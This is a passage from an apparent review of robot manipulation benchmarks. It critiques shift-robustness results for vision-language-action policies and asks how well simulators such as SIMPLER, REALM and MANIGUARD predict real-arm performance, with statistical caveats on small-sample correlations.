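All three policies do far better when the destination is blocked and a joint is displaced than when only the destination is blocked. An extra disturbance should not raise success from about 20% to 74%, so the blocking object was probably milder, or sometimes missing, in the combined runs.

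That weakens the first result too. Policies of quite different design all score 12.5%, or one task in eight, and they score about the same when a delay between arm and gripper replaces the new colour. The combined version of the changed opening may be harder than the single one, or impossible in seven of the tasks. The six rounds of review covered only the 1,648 single-shift instances, not the combinations. A demonstration of each combined task would show whether the failures come from the policies or the tasks.

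An experiment on recovery has a similar problem. The designers paused the robot after a runtime shift and then let it continue. π0.5's average success rate rose from 73.8% to 92.7%. But with the pause, it scored exactly 93.1% under ten shifts, including a moved camera and lost commands, which is close to its unshifted rate of 93.3%. The pause may have outlasted the disturbance or kept it from taking effect.

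### Learning from shifted demonstrations

In the last experiment, the designers fine-tuned π0.5 on a mix of 800 ordinary demonstrations and 800 shifted ones that covered five kinds of change. They then tested it on the eight evaluation tasks under the same five kinds of change.

| Change | π0.5 | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Target object moved | 61.9% | 68.8% |
| Destination moved | 71.0% | 73.2% |
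| Obstacle in the path | 19.8% | 96.3% |
| Camera moved | 8.1% | 20.8% |
| Arm in a different pose | 78.7% | 91.7% |
| Average | 47.9% | 70.1% |

Over two thirds of the average gain comes from the obstacle tasks. The jump to 96.3% shows that these tasks were fair in the sense that they could be solved, and that π0.5 had lacked practice with them.

*LIBERO-Pro2.0* describes the eight tasks as held out from this fine-tuning, but the ordinary demonstrations came from all 40 LIBERO tasks, including those eight, so only their shifted versions were new. The experiment supports the claim that π0.5 can learn to avoid obstacles in some tasks and then do so in others it already knows. It doesn't test a kind of shift that was missing from the fine-tuning, and OpenVLA-OFT+ is a reason not to assume such a test would go well. The other policies in the designers' comparison didn't get this fine-tuning,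 so beating them shows little about whether π0.5 is a better model to start from.

### Does the simulator predict the real arm?

Developers who read these scores usually care about how a policy will perform on a real robot. Testing on one is slow, and setting up 10,030 physical scenes is impractical, so it matters whether a policy that fails in simulation also fails in reality.

The modern attempts start with SIMPLER, a set of simulated scenes that Li, Hsu and colleagues published in 2024. They identified differences in appearance and control between simulation and reality as the main obstacles, and pasted backgrounds from real photographs into the simulated images. According to *PolaRiS* (Jain, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), SIMPLER was the first to show that simulation could be used to evaluate manipulation policies made for real robots. But it is a poor predictor of how recent general-purpose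 policies perform on real robots, and its pasted backgrounds don't work with a camera that moves with the robot's wrist.

Jain and colleagues also checked LIBERO by fine-tuning several policies on a 90-task version. Nearly all scored between 90% and 95%, but on real arms the same policies ranged from good to poor.

Their own approach rebuilds a particular room from a short video. They compared six such scenes with the real ones, running each policy 20 times per real scene and 50 times per simulated one. They assessed agreement with the usual measure, the Pearson correlation r, which is 1 when simulated and real scores rise and fall together in a straight line and 0 when they have no linear relation. It averaged 0.9 over the six scenes, and the lowest value was 0.81. They first had to train every policy briefly on about 350 simulated demonstrations from other scenes, because without this step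 the agreement was too weak to rank the policies. Too much of this training weakened the agreement again.

A correlation measured on only a few policies is imprecise, even if it is high. With five policies, a measured r of 0.9 is compatible with a true value from about 0.1 to 0.99, if the scores are roughly normally distributed. *RobotArena ∞* (2025) used even fewer policies when it checked its simulated scenes against reality. It tested three on one task, and two succeeded in both settings while one failed in both.

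### Agreement under shifts

A simulator can correctly predict which policy is best in an ordinary tabletop scene but wrongly predict what happens when the lighting changes. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) tested this with five policies and nine tasks, applying the same kinds of shift in three simulators and on a real arm, over 11,800 simulated episodes and 1,115 real ones. The table gives the rank correlation between each simulator's ordering of the policies and the real ordering (1 means the same order, 0 means no relation).

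| What changed | VLA-Arena | SIMPLER | REALM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance (blur, contrast, lighting) | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Object layout | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Wording of the instruction | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Unfamiliar objects | 0.5 | not tested | 0.7 |

VLA-Arena got the order exactly right for reworded instructions but was no use for changes in appearance, a difference that a single figure for "agreement with reality" would hide. REALM, which aims for realistic images and matches the real robot's controls, was the most consistent, with an average of 0.70. It also correctly ranked the shifts by how much they hurt performance on the real arm, with unfamiliar objects worst, followed by layout, wording and appearance. In VLA-Arena, layout did the most damage.

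With five policies, though, a random order reaches 0.7 or more about 12% of the time. The ranking from real robots is also uncertain, because five episodes per task make only about 45 for each policy and kind of shift. A success rate near 50% then has a standard error of over 7 points, so two policies would have to differ by about 20 points for the real trials to reliably tell them apart.

As in Jain and colleagues' work, a little training in the simulator improved the match between simulated and real results. REALM's average rank correlation rose from 0.70 to 0.875. Ten demonstrations per task worked best. With 20, the simulator was worse at showing which shifts hurt performance most than it was with none, perhaps because the policies had fitted the simulated scenes too closely. The researchers chose the best number by checking against the real results, so a developer who uses it should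 expect somewhat weaker agreement on new tasks. The demonstrations also came from the test conditions, so the adapted policies' scores are no longer zero-shot.

*WorldComposer* (2026) reports a correlation of r = 0.91 across three tasks, four policies and several levels of difficulty. Pooling results can make a simulator look better than it is. Suppose policy A scores 92% and policy B 88% on an easy task in simulation, but their scores are reversed in reality. On a hard task, A scores 12% and B 8% in simulation, and their real scores are again reversed. The simulator ranks the policies wrongly on both tasks, yet the pooled correlation is 0.995 because it mostly reflects the difference in difficulty between the tasks. *WorldComposer* also reports that the policy rankings were preserved, which the correlation alone could not have shown.

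Some simulators are themselves learned from video of robots. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) found strong agreement between simulated and real results for four kinds of policy on four tasks, with 20 starting positions each, all from the range the simulator had trained on. The result supports using the simulator to choose between checkpoints under familiar conditions, but a shifted test would take both the simulator and the policy outside their training ranges. Jain and colleagues tried a different learned simulator on more varied scenes, and it often generated false outcomes when the gripper touched an object.

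The clearest evidence on the direction of a shift's effect comes from *MANIGUARD* (2026), a benchmark for safe manipulation. It compared three policies in four matched settings, giving 12 pairs of simulated and real scores. The policies ranked in the same order in simulation and on real robots in all four settings. Moving from familiar to shifted conditions changed the simulated and real scores in the same direction in every case but one, where the real success rate was already at its minimum. The correlation between simulated and real task success was 0.91. A high correlation doesn't make the size of a simulated drop reliable, because simulated success rates that were all half the real ones would still correlate perfectly with them.

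The simulated and real results did not agree on the rate of safety violations. Their correlation was 0.09, and only two of the simulator's six orderings held on the real robot. However, one policy knocked an object over before opening a drawer both in simulation and on the real arm. A developer can therefore use the simulator to discover that a policy does this, but has to run the real arm to measure how often it happens.
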